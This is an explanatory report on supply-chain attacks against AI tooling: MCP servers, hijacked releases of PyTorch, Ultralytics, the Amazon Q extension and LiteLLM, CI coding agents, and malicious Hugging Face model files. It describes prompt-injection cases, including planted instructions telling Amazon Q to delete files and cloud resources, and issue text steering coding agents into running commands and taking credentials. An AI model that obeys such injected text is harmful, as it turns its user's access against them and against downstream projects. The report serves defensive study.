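Estimates of how many servers are carelessly written vary with what researchers count. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Li and Gao's rates ran from 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry. For *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Zha, Li and colleagues collected 10,121 servers between April and July 2025 and searched them with a tool that combines language models with conventional code analysis. The tool reported 27,123 possible flaws, most often excessive access to files or data, or input that could run as a command. Analysts tried to reproduce the 150 flaws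 reported in a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124.

Nearly a third of the reports concerned combinations of tools on one server. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that runs shell commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, and another tool that writes files. An attacker can have the second tool write a script containing `rm` and then have the first tool run it, which the first tool allows because the script's name looks harmless. The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 combinations in the sample. When they called only the last tool in each of the 19, the attack never worked, so checking tools one at a time misses these attacks, as it does for combinations of skills.

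These results assume an attacker who can call the server's tools. If only the owner's agent uses the server, the attacker must first get instructions to that agent, for example through a poisoned description or an email. Servers on the open internet can be easier to reach. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 live servers, most of which did not use OAuth, a standard way to control access. Shaikh and Montaruli report, apparently from the same scan, that 40.55% required no authentication at all.

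Few of these flaws appear in public vulnerability records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 of 119 CVE records as MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026, most of them critical or high in severity.

### Who is supposed to check

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, covering poisoned descriptions, tools that change after approval and related gaps in checking. The organisations rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the program hosting the agent should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework, answered that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies. Microsoft argued that an attacker would already need to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as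 they would any outside service, but agreed to explain the risk in its documentation.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a server that runs on the user's computer, where trusting the server already means trusting its code. It is weaker for a remote server. Somebody who connects a weather service has agreed to receive forecasts, and has probably not considered that its tool description could redirect their email. The frameworks put text from every server into the same context, so a user who trusts a server for one purpose is in practice trusting it with every other server's tools.

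The 2025 versions of the MCP specification cover part of this problem. They say that developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and should get the user's consent before calling a tool. They also say that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. The host program's developer decides how to ask for consent, and the user decides which servers to trust.

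A host could check descriptions itself. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool by name. Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend storing a hash of each description and warning the user when it changes, which none of the frameworks did. This would detect later changes, even on a remote server where pinning a package doesn't help, but it wouldn't detect a description that was malicious from the start.

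MCP's official registry opened in preview in September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared. At launch it checked publishers' identities but left code scanning to package registries such as npm and to other catalogues that reuse its listings. Publishers had to prove control of a GitHub account or web domain to list a server under its name, and the registry confirmed that the listed package belonged to the same publisher. These checks would have stopped phanpak from listing the package under Postmark's domain, but not from listing it under a personal GitHub name or uploading it straight to npm.

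## Hijacked releases of AI libraries and coding tools

A careful user could have noticed that Postmark had never published postmark-mcp. A malicious version of software they already use is much harder to avoid when it comes from the usual source. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often under lookalike names. Less often, attackers get their code into a widely used package, and then every routine installation or update can deliver it.

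Attackers have hijacked releases of AI libraries and coding tools several times since 2022. In the four best-documented cases, they got in through a package name, a shared build cache, an access token with too many permissions, and a security scanner.

### PyTorch's nightly build, December 2022

PyTorch, a library for training and running neural networks, publishes a nightly build for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index. Python's installation tool, pip, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's index, so people who installed the nightly build with pip got the malicious package. This kind of attack, called dependency confusion, did not require breaking into PyTorch's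 systems.

The package contained a program that collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep passwords and API keys in them. The program also read the user's SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, skipping any over about 100 kilobytes. It sent all of this out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups computers constantly make to find internet addresses.

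According to PyTorch, the program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so installing the nightly build alone did not start it. The project has not published how many victims there were.

The malicious package was available from 25 to 30 December. PyTorch learned of it on the afternoon of the 30th, but did not explain how in its notice. The project withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a placeholder package under the new name on PyPI. The placeholder was the more important step, because an attacker could otherwise have registered the new name too.

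The package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). But a harmless test of the name clash would have needed only a short message from each machine, not the owner's SSH keys. People whose keys had been collected could not verify the deletion, so they had to replace their keys.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognising objects in images, which had been downloaded about 61 million times by the time of the attack. The project builds and publishes its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a series of automated jobs, called a workflow, whenever something happens in a repository. The attacker got into those jobs in four steps.

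1. On 4 December an account named openimbot opened two draft pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The attacker had written shell commands into the names of the branches.
2. A workflow responded to the proposals with a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gives a job the project's own permissions even when the proposal comes from a stranger. The workflow pasted the branch name into a shell command, and the shell ran the attacker's part of it.
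3. The attacker's code altered the build cache, a store of files that the project's jobs share to save time.
4. The real release job restored the altered files from the cache, built the package and published it with a program for mining cryptocurrency inside.

The second step exploits the same kind of flaw as the one in the travel skill, which pasted a city name into a shell. Ultralytics's developers patched the flaw in August 2024 but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after announcing the fix, according to Nesbitt's (2026) study of the security of Python projects on GitHub.

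Four malicious versions of the Ultralytics package followed. The times come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), and the descriptions of the code come from *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

| Version | When users could get it (UTC) | How it reached PyPI | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51, to 5 December, 09:15 | The project's release workflow | Started a miner on Linux and newer Macs when a program loaded a YOLO model |
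| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 to 13:47 | The project's release workflow | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, from 01:41, for about eight hours | Direct upload by the attacker | Sent environment variables and a list of files to the attacker on import |
| 8.3.46 | Later on 7 December | Direct upload by the attacker | Started a miner on Linux on import |

Users were the first to notice that the Ultralytics library had been compromised. According to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), one user saw that the code of version 8.3.41 on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the processor was running at full load. Google's notebook service Colab banned some people who had installed the library, because the cryptocurrency mining looked like abuse of their accounts.

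Version 8.3.45 sent the variables it stole to a free public web service that stored only the first 100 requests, and the address for Linux machines reached that limit in 43 seconds. Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer read the log on the attacker's page. Each infected run had sent two requests, so the log covered about 50 runs, of which 44 were in GitHub Actions. Most of these early runs were therefore on other projects' build systems, which often hold the credentials for publishing more software.

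#### What the signed build records showed

Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI accepts uploads from one named workflow. The workflow gets a credential that expires within minutes, so the project does not have to store a permanent one. Each release also gets an attestation, a signed record of the workflow and commit that produced it.

For the first two versions, these records showed that the project's real workflow had published the package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that this narrowed the search considerably, because the malicious code must have been in the repository or been added during the build. The records did not show which, and they did not reveal that anything was wrong, since every statement in them was true.

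The second pair of versions had no attestations and matched no changes in the repository. Investigators concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with an older API token, a permanent credential that the project had not revoked after moving to Trusted Publishing. The developers had published two clean versions in between, but the token still worked. An installation tool that checked for an attestation from Ultralytics could have refused the new versions, but PyPI described such checks as future work.

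Nesbitt differs on one point, writing that the release workflow uploaded the first versions with a stored token. PyPI's account is more reliable here because it is based on the attestations and Sigstore's public log.

Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing, and PyPI rejected this, according to *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024). PyPI was right that the signing worked as designed, but anyone who took a valid attestation as a sign of safety would have installed the miner. In response, PyPI planned to identify old tokens that projects no longer use and to warn projects that had set up an extra approval step for releases without making PyPI require it.

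### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent with an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The person who claimed responsibility for the attack told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

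AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to commit code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically packaged that code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon published on 17 July.

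The inserted code contained an instruction that described the job as cleaning the system and directed Amazon Q to delete the user's files, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). In the user's AWS cloud account, the agent was to remove stored data, shut down virtual servers and delete user accounts. The attacker did not have to write a program for this, because the agent already had the tools and could use the engineer's credentials.

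A syntax error kept the code from running, so AWS found no damage to any customer. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the model would have followed the instructions. Amazon delivered the text as part of its own product, so filters that check incoming content could not have caught it. Press reports called the incident a prompt injection, although the agent did not read the text in a web page or an email.

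The public learned of the attack from the attacker, who contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines criticises Amazon's first response as opaque and dates its first public acknowledgement to 23 July, six days after the release. AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also registered a CVE and advised users to remove 1.84.0, even though the malicious code could not run. AWS does not give the date of the withdrawal, so the exact exposure time is unclear.

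### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call models from many companies through a single interface. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Attackers reached it through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers ran on their code.

The chain began about a month earlier. In late February, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw found that Trivy's workflows used `pull_request_target` unsafely and took an access token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the access survived. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub component. A tag is a version label that whoever controls the repository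 can move, so projects that requested an old, trusted version by its tag now got the attackers' code.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the theft to three weaknesses in their build system. It installed the Trivy scanner without pinning a version, ran every build step in one shared environment, and kept permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI in that environment. Trivy did not need those credentials but could read them.

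LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers then bypassed the build system and uploaded two versions straight to PyPI, but CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote that the poisoned build had published them. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts describe different stages of one attack. The direct upload is better supported, because an official advisory on the malicious releases describes a stolen token followed by an upload, and the project's GitHub repository had no matching release.

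#### What the two versions did

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code was in the file that runs the proxy server, so it could run only when an application loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file named litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files every time it starts, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the same installation, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

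FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected SSH keys, credentials for the three big cloud services, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables. It encrypted these and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had chosen to look official. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run software together, it read the whole cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer.

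#### How a crash exposed the malware

A programming mistake by the attackers exposed malware that would otherwise have run quietly. At 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. The server needed LiteLLM and fetched the newest version. The malware started a second Python process, which read the same .pth file and started a third, and so on until the laptop froze. The transcript published by FutureSearch (2026) shows how the engineer investigated the crash with Claude Code and found the malicious file.

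To slow the response, the attackers used a hijacked GitHub account with access to the project to close the public report of the problem, while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. They also made 70 of the company's private repositories public, according to Proulx (2026), a researcher at Boost Security.

#### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's maintainers say the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI says it took 2 hours and 32 minutes, and that the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

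PyPI also counts more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. It estimates that LiteLLM is installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only about 68,000 downloads across all versions in 40 minutes, so the longer time fits its figures much better. But FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, which agrees with the maintainers' account. The difference remains unexplained, but it matters little to users in practice because LiteLLM advises treating any installation before 16:00 UTC that day as suspect.

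The numbers are large because few projects pin LiteLLM to a specific version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM accepted the bad versions. The project's official Docker image, which bundles the software with its dependencies, was unaffected because LiteLLM had pinned the versions that went into it.

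#### Counting the victims

As with postmark-mcp, download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. The best-known confirmed victim is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but it is unclear how the gang got the data.

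In August 2026 CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations, compiled from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. The list includes NVIDIA, Siemens and FedEx. News coverage linked it to LiteLLM, and SOCRadar described the incident in a headline as a breach that exposed over 2,500 companies.

SOCRadar's analysis contradicts its headline. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations, and in 95% of them the attackers had begun collecting files before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March. The collection started on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy release, so most of these organisations evidently lost data through the Trivy scanner. Only about 100 first appear in the records on the day of the LiteLLM attack, but this is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because the files come from build systems and may leave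 out laptops and servers. CloudSEK stresses that being on the list does not mean that anyone has used an organisation's stolen credentials.

In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use credentials stolen in the campaign long after the theft. SOCRadar has seen a broker offer more than 150 gigabytes of the stolen data on Telegram.

#### What LiteLLM and PyPI changed

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate. Within a week, the project released version 1.83.0 through a new build system that separates testing, scanning and publishing, so a scanner can no longer reach the publishing credentials. The project also moved to Trusted Publishing and began signing its Docker images.

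PyPI's main advice to users is to set a *cooldown*, which makes the installation tool ignore any version newer than a set age, such as three days. Both estimates of the exposure time are much shorter than that, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked both versions. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, although some update tools exempt them.

Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to install new versions, because PyPI relies on security researchers who scan uploads without installing them on machines that matter. In this case a victim raised the alarm, and only because they received the new version within minutes of its release. But PyPI credits researchers' reports with triggering an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, another package that TeamPCP hijacked days later, though that still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

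### Why thieves target AI libraries

LiteLLM passes requests to paid models, so the machine it runs on usually holds API keys for several of them. The malware searched specifically for the variables that hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. A thief with such a key can use the models at the owner's expense and may be able to reach data the owner has stored with the provider. Machines that train or serve models also tend to hold cloud credentials, which they use to fetch datasets and start other machines. Such machines also have a lot of computing power, which the attacker wanted from most of Ultralytics' users.

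AI libraries are also installed as dependencies of other software. The FutureSearch engineer got LiteLLM by starting a connector that depended on it. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and the experiment-tracking tool MLflow also depended on it, so a company that checked only the packages it had chosen itself could have missed it.

The appeal of AI tools to attackers can be overstated. In SOCRadar's records, 157 organisations exposed an OpenAI key, but 321 exposed an AWS key and 1,001 exposed generic login tokens. Most of these thefts came through Trivy, a scanner with no particular connection to AI, so the records mainly show what build systems contain. SOCRadar presents the incident as the first large demonstration of what happens when attackers compromise an AI "control point", although its own evidence indicates that the scanner did far more of the damage.

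Credentials for publishing software are perhaps the most valuable thing for an attacker to steal, because they can be used to compromise another project. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen tokens to publish malicious releases, which steal more tokens. Attackers compromised Trivy, then LiteLLM, then Telnyx in this way.

### Agents that work inside build systems

Many projects now run a coding agent as an automated job. When someone opens an issue (a public bug report or request), the agent reads and sorts it, and sometimes drafts a fix. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, and the agent runs on a build machine that may hold the project's access tokens.

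At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from Novee showed that an attacker could exploit this with one issue. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that they tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories with the default settings. The attacker writes instructions into the issue, and the agent follows them with the permissions of its job, which lets the attacker run commands on the build machine or obtain its credentials. If those credentials can change the code or publish a release, the attacker could then reach everyone who installs the software. Indirect prompt injection normally affects one user's session, but here it can start a supply chain attack.

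The weaknesses were mostly in the programs around the models that control what an agent can run and read. Anthropic issued several patches and registered a CVE for the flaw in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, the researchers bypassed limits on which shell commands the agent could use. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which content the agent trusts when nobody is there to approve its actions.

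The problem with Codex was more persistent. Codex takes standing instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, which one stage of the workflow could write to. An attacker who influenced the first stage could leave instructions there for the later ones. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository, and its documentation now describes the file as untrusted input, but other projects that pass a shared folder between agents may still have the weakness.

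These were demonstrations by researchers, and the vendors have responded. Criminals already use the older form of the attack, which needs no agent. In April 2026 they used it against elementary-data, a Python package whose workflow pasted the text of issue comments into a shell command. A two-day-old account left a comment containing a command, and ten minutes later a malicious version was on PyPI. Nesbitt's scanner had flagged the vulnerable line three weeks earlier. The attack depended on a mistake in the workflow's code, but an agent that obeys what it reads can be exposed even if every line of the workflow is correct.

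The usual remedy for both is to keep publishing credentials out of the job that reads strangers' text, and to run the release in a separate job that takes nothing from the first. Underhill adds that organisations should recheck agents' behaviour when default settings change.

### Trusted Publishing under attack

After the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, PyPI recommended Trusted Publishing, but many projects have yet to adopt it. In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the GitHub repositories behind Python packages and found about 56,000 that used the standard tool for publishing to PyPI. About 22% of them had switched to Trusted Publishing, while the rest still appeared to store a permanent token.

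In April 2026, attackers hijacked lightning, a library for training models, using only an old permanent token. The token had leaked by some route other than the project's release workflow, which had nothing wrong with it. Nesbitt judges that Trusted Publishing alone would have stopped the attack.

In May, attackers published malicious versions of mistralai, the Python library for Mistral's models, and of guardrails-ai, which developers use to check what models produce. Much as in the Ultralytics attack, they used a pull request from outside the project to poison a build cache. When the release job restored the cache, the malicious code ran and took the short-lived credential for publishing to PyPI from the machine's memory. PyPI accepted the upload because the genuine workflow had requested the credential, which made it valid.

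Nesbitt counts 1,348 repositories with the combination of weaknesses that this attack needs. The number of exposed projects is probably lower, since the scan covers only workflow files and misses protections set up elsewhere. The fix is simply not to restore a shared cache in jobs that build or publish a release. But publicity seems to prompt developers to act only briefly. Among PyPI's most important packages, the number of unpinned workflow components fell by 15% in the weeks of April after the Trivy attack and then stopped falling.

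npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had a different problem with its own version of Trusted Publishing. It recognised an approved repository by its name, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent identity number. Names can change hands, as the takeovers of abandoned skill repositories had shown, so a new holder of the old name could potentially publish as the original project without stealing a credential. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

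Those packages were open to takeover, but there is no evidence here that anyone had taken them over. Bloom blocked a customer's agent as it tried to install one of them. The company also found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer, and nearly 350 on a developer's, without a person choosing each one. Bloom sells protection against this, and its customers may not be typical. Even so, the figures suggest that developers who research each package before installing it now see only some of the packages that end up on their machines.

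### A false Claude Code extension, November 2026

Attackers can also use a product's name without compromising its release process. On 2 November 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that an attacker had published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the editor Cursor. The extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, which can give an attacker access to the computer through an outgoing connection. Firewalls often allow such connections even when they block incoming ones.

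An engineer who searched for Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace would have recognized both the product and the marketplace. A cooldown might have helped if the marketplace had removed the extension quickly.

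## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public registry of AI models, and anyone with an account can upload one. Its users added 1.4 million models in 2025, according to JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). Of the registries JFrog tracks, only Docker Hub, which hosts packaged applications, gained more.

As with AI libraries, an attacker who gets code into a model may reach the training data and cloud storage of the machine that loads it. In *Supply Chain Threats* (2023), HiddenLayer demonstrated this by using a hijacked model on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building models, to steal training data from a badly configured storage area.

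### Why loading a model can run code

While a program uses a model, the model exists in memory as Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers. To load a saved model, the program has to rebuild those objects from a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them, which the loader follows in order. The loader might create a number, put values in a list, find a function, and then call it with those values. The format allows function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt from plain data alone. Loading an ordinary PyTorch file, for instance, calls a PyTorch function to reassemble each array.

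Pickle itself doesn't restrict which functions a file may call. In simplified form, a harmless file could contain these instructions:

```
find the function    print
make the text        "Hello from the model file"
call the function with the text
stop
```

Loading this file with Python's standard pickle loader displays the greeting, even though the program that loads it contains no print command. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that starts another program, which would then run with the privileges of whoever loaded the file. The user can't prevent this by inspecting the model after loading it, because the call happens during loading.

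When loaded, some files rebuild an object that looks like a model but runs the attacker's code only when the program uses it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined 41 malicious models from Hugging Face and found that 22 acted during loading and 19 afterwards.

### What safer loading removes, and what it leaves

The safetensors format stores the arrays and a short header with their names, types and sizes. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the greeting file could not exist in this format.

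PyTorch's restricted loading mode still reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. It would reject the greeting file with an error. The setting `weights_only=True` turns the mode on and has been the default since PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025. Programmers can still turn it off, and some do because an older model won't load otherwise.

Any list of permitted functions risks blocking legitimate models. PickleBall, a research tool, creates a separate list for each machine learning library. In Ali and Case's comparison, it blocked all 84 malicious model files but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. Developers whose models are wrongly blocked have an incentive to disable the protection.

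Neither safetensors nor the restricted mode covers the other files in a model's repository. If a model has an unusual design, its author may supply Python code that defines it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using models, runs this code if the programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Loading the model can then run an attacker's program even if the weights are in safetensors format.

Configuration files, which tell the library which components to use and how to set them up, are another route of attack. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on configurations that trigger code during loading even when the weights are unchanged.

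Other model formats have similar problems. Keras, a machine learning library, lets a model include layers made of arbitrary Python code, and has a safe mode that blocks them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports vulnerabilities in both Keras and Skops, a library for sharing simpler statistical models. The researchers' test files opened a command shell during loading. Users who chose a safer way of loading therefore still depended on its developers to have implemented it correctly.

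Many repositories contain both safetensors and pickle versions of a model, and some contain only the pickle. A safetensors file does not protect a program that loads the pickle instead. Programmers can set `use_safetensors=True` to make Transformers refuse the pickle, but the weights may still contain a backdoor learned in training, which no file format can prevent.

### How many malicious models are attacks

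JFrog reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, the first year it included the site in its count. That is about one for every 2,800 models added that year. JFrog says the malicious models carried working code to steal credentials, run system commands or open reverse shells. Its summary of the findings, *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline* (2026), does not separate models uploaded by attackers from those uploaded by researchers testing scanners, so the total can't be treated as a count of attacks.

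Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in an isolated environment and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. It found 41 malicious models, or about one in 2,600, which is close to JFrog's rate.

The researchers classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Most of the others appear to be tests, and 31 have "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, in their names. One account had uploaded nine of them. A name does not prove good intentions, but an attacker who wanted people to install a model would be unlikely to call it "picklescan-bypass-poc".

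One of the two malware samples was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell to a server on Amazon's cloud. The file had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

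The other sample posed as an adapter for an existing model. When loaded, it collected information about the computer, its user accounts and its environment variables, and sent everything to outside servers. Nobody had downloaded it by the time of the scan. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but the file was still on the site in September.

Even these two might have been tests rather than criminal attacks. The first came from an account named LQCTestingSpace, and the second was named test-lora-weights. Both would still have harmed anyone who loaded them.

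Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models, two of which they also call real-world malware. One had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, most of them probably by automated systems.

Over the whole period, the researchers identified four real-world samples among 146 malicious models. If the same proportion held for JFrog's 495, about 14 would be attacks. This estimate is rough because JFrog examined a different period and used its own criteria.

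Tests are common in older collections too. Of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall comparison, 16 only print text, like the greeting example, and four write harmless files. According to Ali and Case, an earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (2024), found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. That is about a third of the rate Ali and Case found, but the studies' methods differ too much to establish that attacks have become more common.

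Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, and found nothing malicious on either site. This may be because people who want to test whether a file gets past a registry's scanners have little reason to upload it anywhere but Hugging Face. In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues described Hugging Face as the only major model registry with built-in scanners.

JFrog cites its 495 models as evidence that companies overestimate their control over the models they use. In its survey of organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 96% of respondents had some kind of approved list of models. JFrog argues that a list is useless as a security control if nobody scans the models on it. That is reasonable, but JFrog gives no evidence that any of the 495 were on a company's list, and it sells the scanning it recommends.

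### How often scanners miss malicious files

Most scanners search a model file for functions that could do harm, without loading the file. Hugging Face uses one such scanner, PickleScan, and also displays results from JFrog and the security company Protect AI. Ali and Case tested four such scanners on the 41 models they had found and on the PickleBall files, then compared the results with ModelShield's.

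| Scanner | Missed, of 41 malicious models uploaded in spring 2026 | Missed, of 84 malicious files in the PickleBall set | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29 (71%) | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 18 (44%) | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 8 (20%) | 82 (98%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 3 (7%) | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 (44%) | 0 |

ModelShield detected all 41 malicious files, but the researchers had used it to find them, so this score doesn't show how many malicious files it would miss. It missed 37 of the PickleBall files. Most did nothing harmful when they ran, and others needed Windows or software that the test machine did not have. Fickling's two results differ so much because it could not read the archive format that PyTorch uses for most of its model files.

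PickleScan missed 44% of the models in one set and 6% in the other. Many models in the first set were designed to get past scanners, and some even named the scanner in their titles, so the high miss rate is not surprising. The 6% figure is a better guide to how often PickleScan misses files from careless attackers. But these scanners are free to download, and a careful attacker can keep changing a file until none of them flags it. In another test, which used 29 published methods for evading scanners, none of the four scanners caught more than 19.

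Hugging Face's own scanning did worse on the 41 models than any of the four tools. When Ali and Case ran their scan, Hugging Face had flagged six of the models and some of the files in a seventh. It had missed the other 34, including the one disguised as Qwen2.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) identified 13,466 files on Hugging Face in formats that can run code. The site's scanner had not flagged 8,329 of them (62%), mainly because it checked only pickle and closely related formats. A file in an unsafe format is not necessarily malicious, so this result does not show that the scanner missed 62% of attacks.

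False alarms may be the bigger problem for users. Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 models from their sample, and at least one scanner flagged 565. They inspected these by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield had found five of the eight. A developer who investigated every warning would dismiss about 70 harmless models for each malicious one.

### When a stranger takes over a model's name

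A user can also receive a malicious model from a name that was once safe. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author and title, such as `anna/translator`. If Anna deletes her account, a stranger can register the name `anna` and upload a different model called `translator`. Every program that still requests `anna/translator` will then receive the stranger's model. Strangers can register the names of the abandoned GitHub accounts behind some skills in the same way.

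In September 2025, Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* reported this weakness in thousands of open-source projects and in two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services' catalogues included Hugging Face models whose original authors' account names were available to register. A customer might reasonably assume that Google or Microsoft had vetted a model in its own catalogue.

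If Anna deletes her account, programs that use her model will fail until the stranger uploads a replacement, and the failures may alert the programs' owners. If Anna has moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. SC Media explains that this redirect stops working if Anna's old account no longer exists and a stranger registers its name and uploads a model with the same title. The programs then switch to the stranger's model without interruption, so their owners get no such warning.

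Unit 42's researchers registered some of the abandoned names and showed that a replacement model could open a reverse shell on a system that deployed it. SecurityWeek describes their demonstration against Vertex AI, which lets customers deploy Hugging Face models directly. The reports do not describe any criminal use of the method.

After the disclosure, Google began scanning its catalogue every day for models whose original owners had gone. This helps its own customers but not programs that fetch models directly from Hugging Face. As with plugins, developers of those programs can keep their own copy of a model or pin the model to a commit hash. A pinned program would stop with an error instead of loading the stranger's model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face recommends pinning in its documentation but does not require it.

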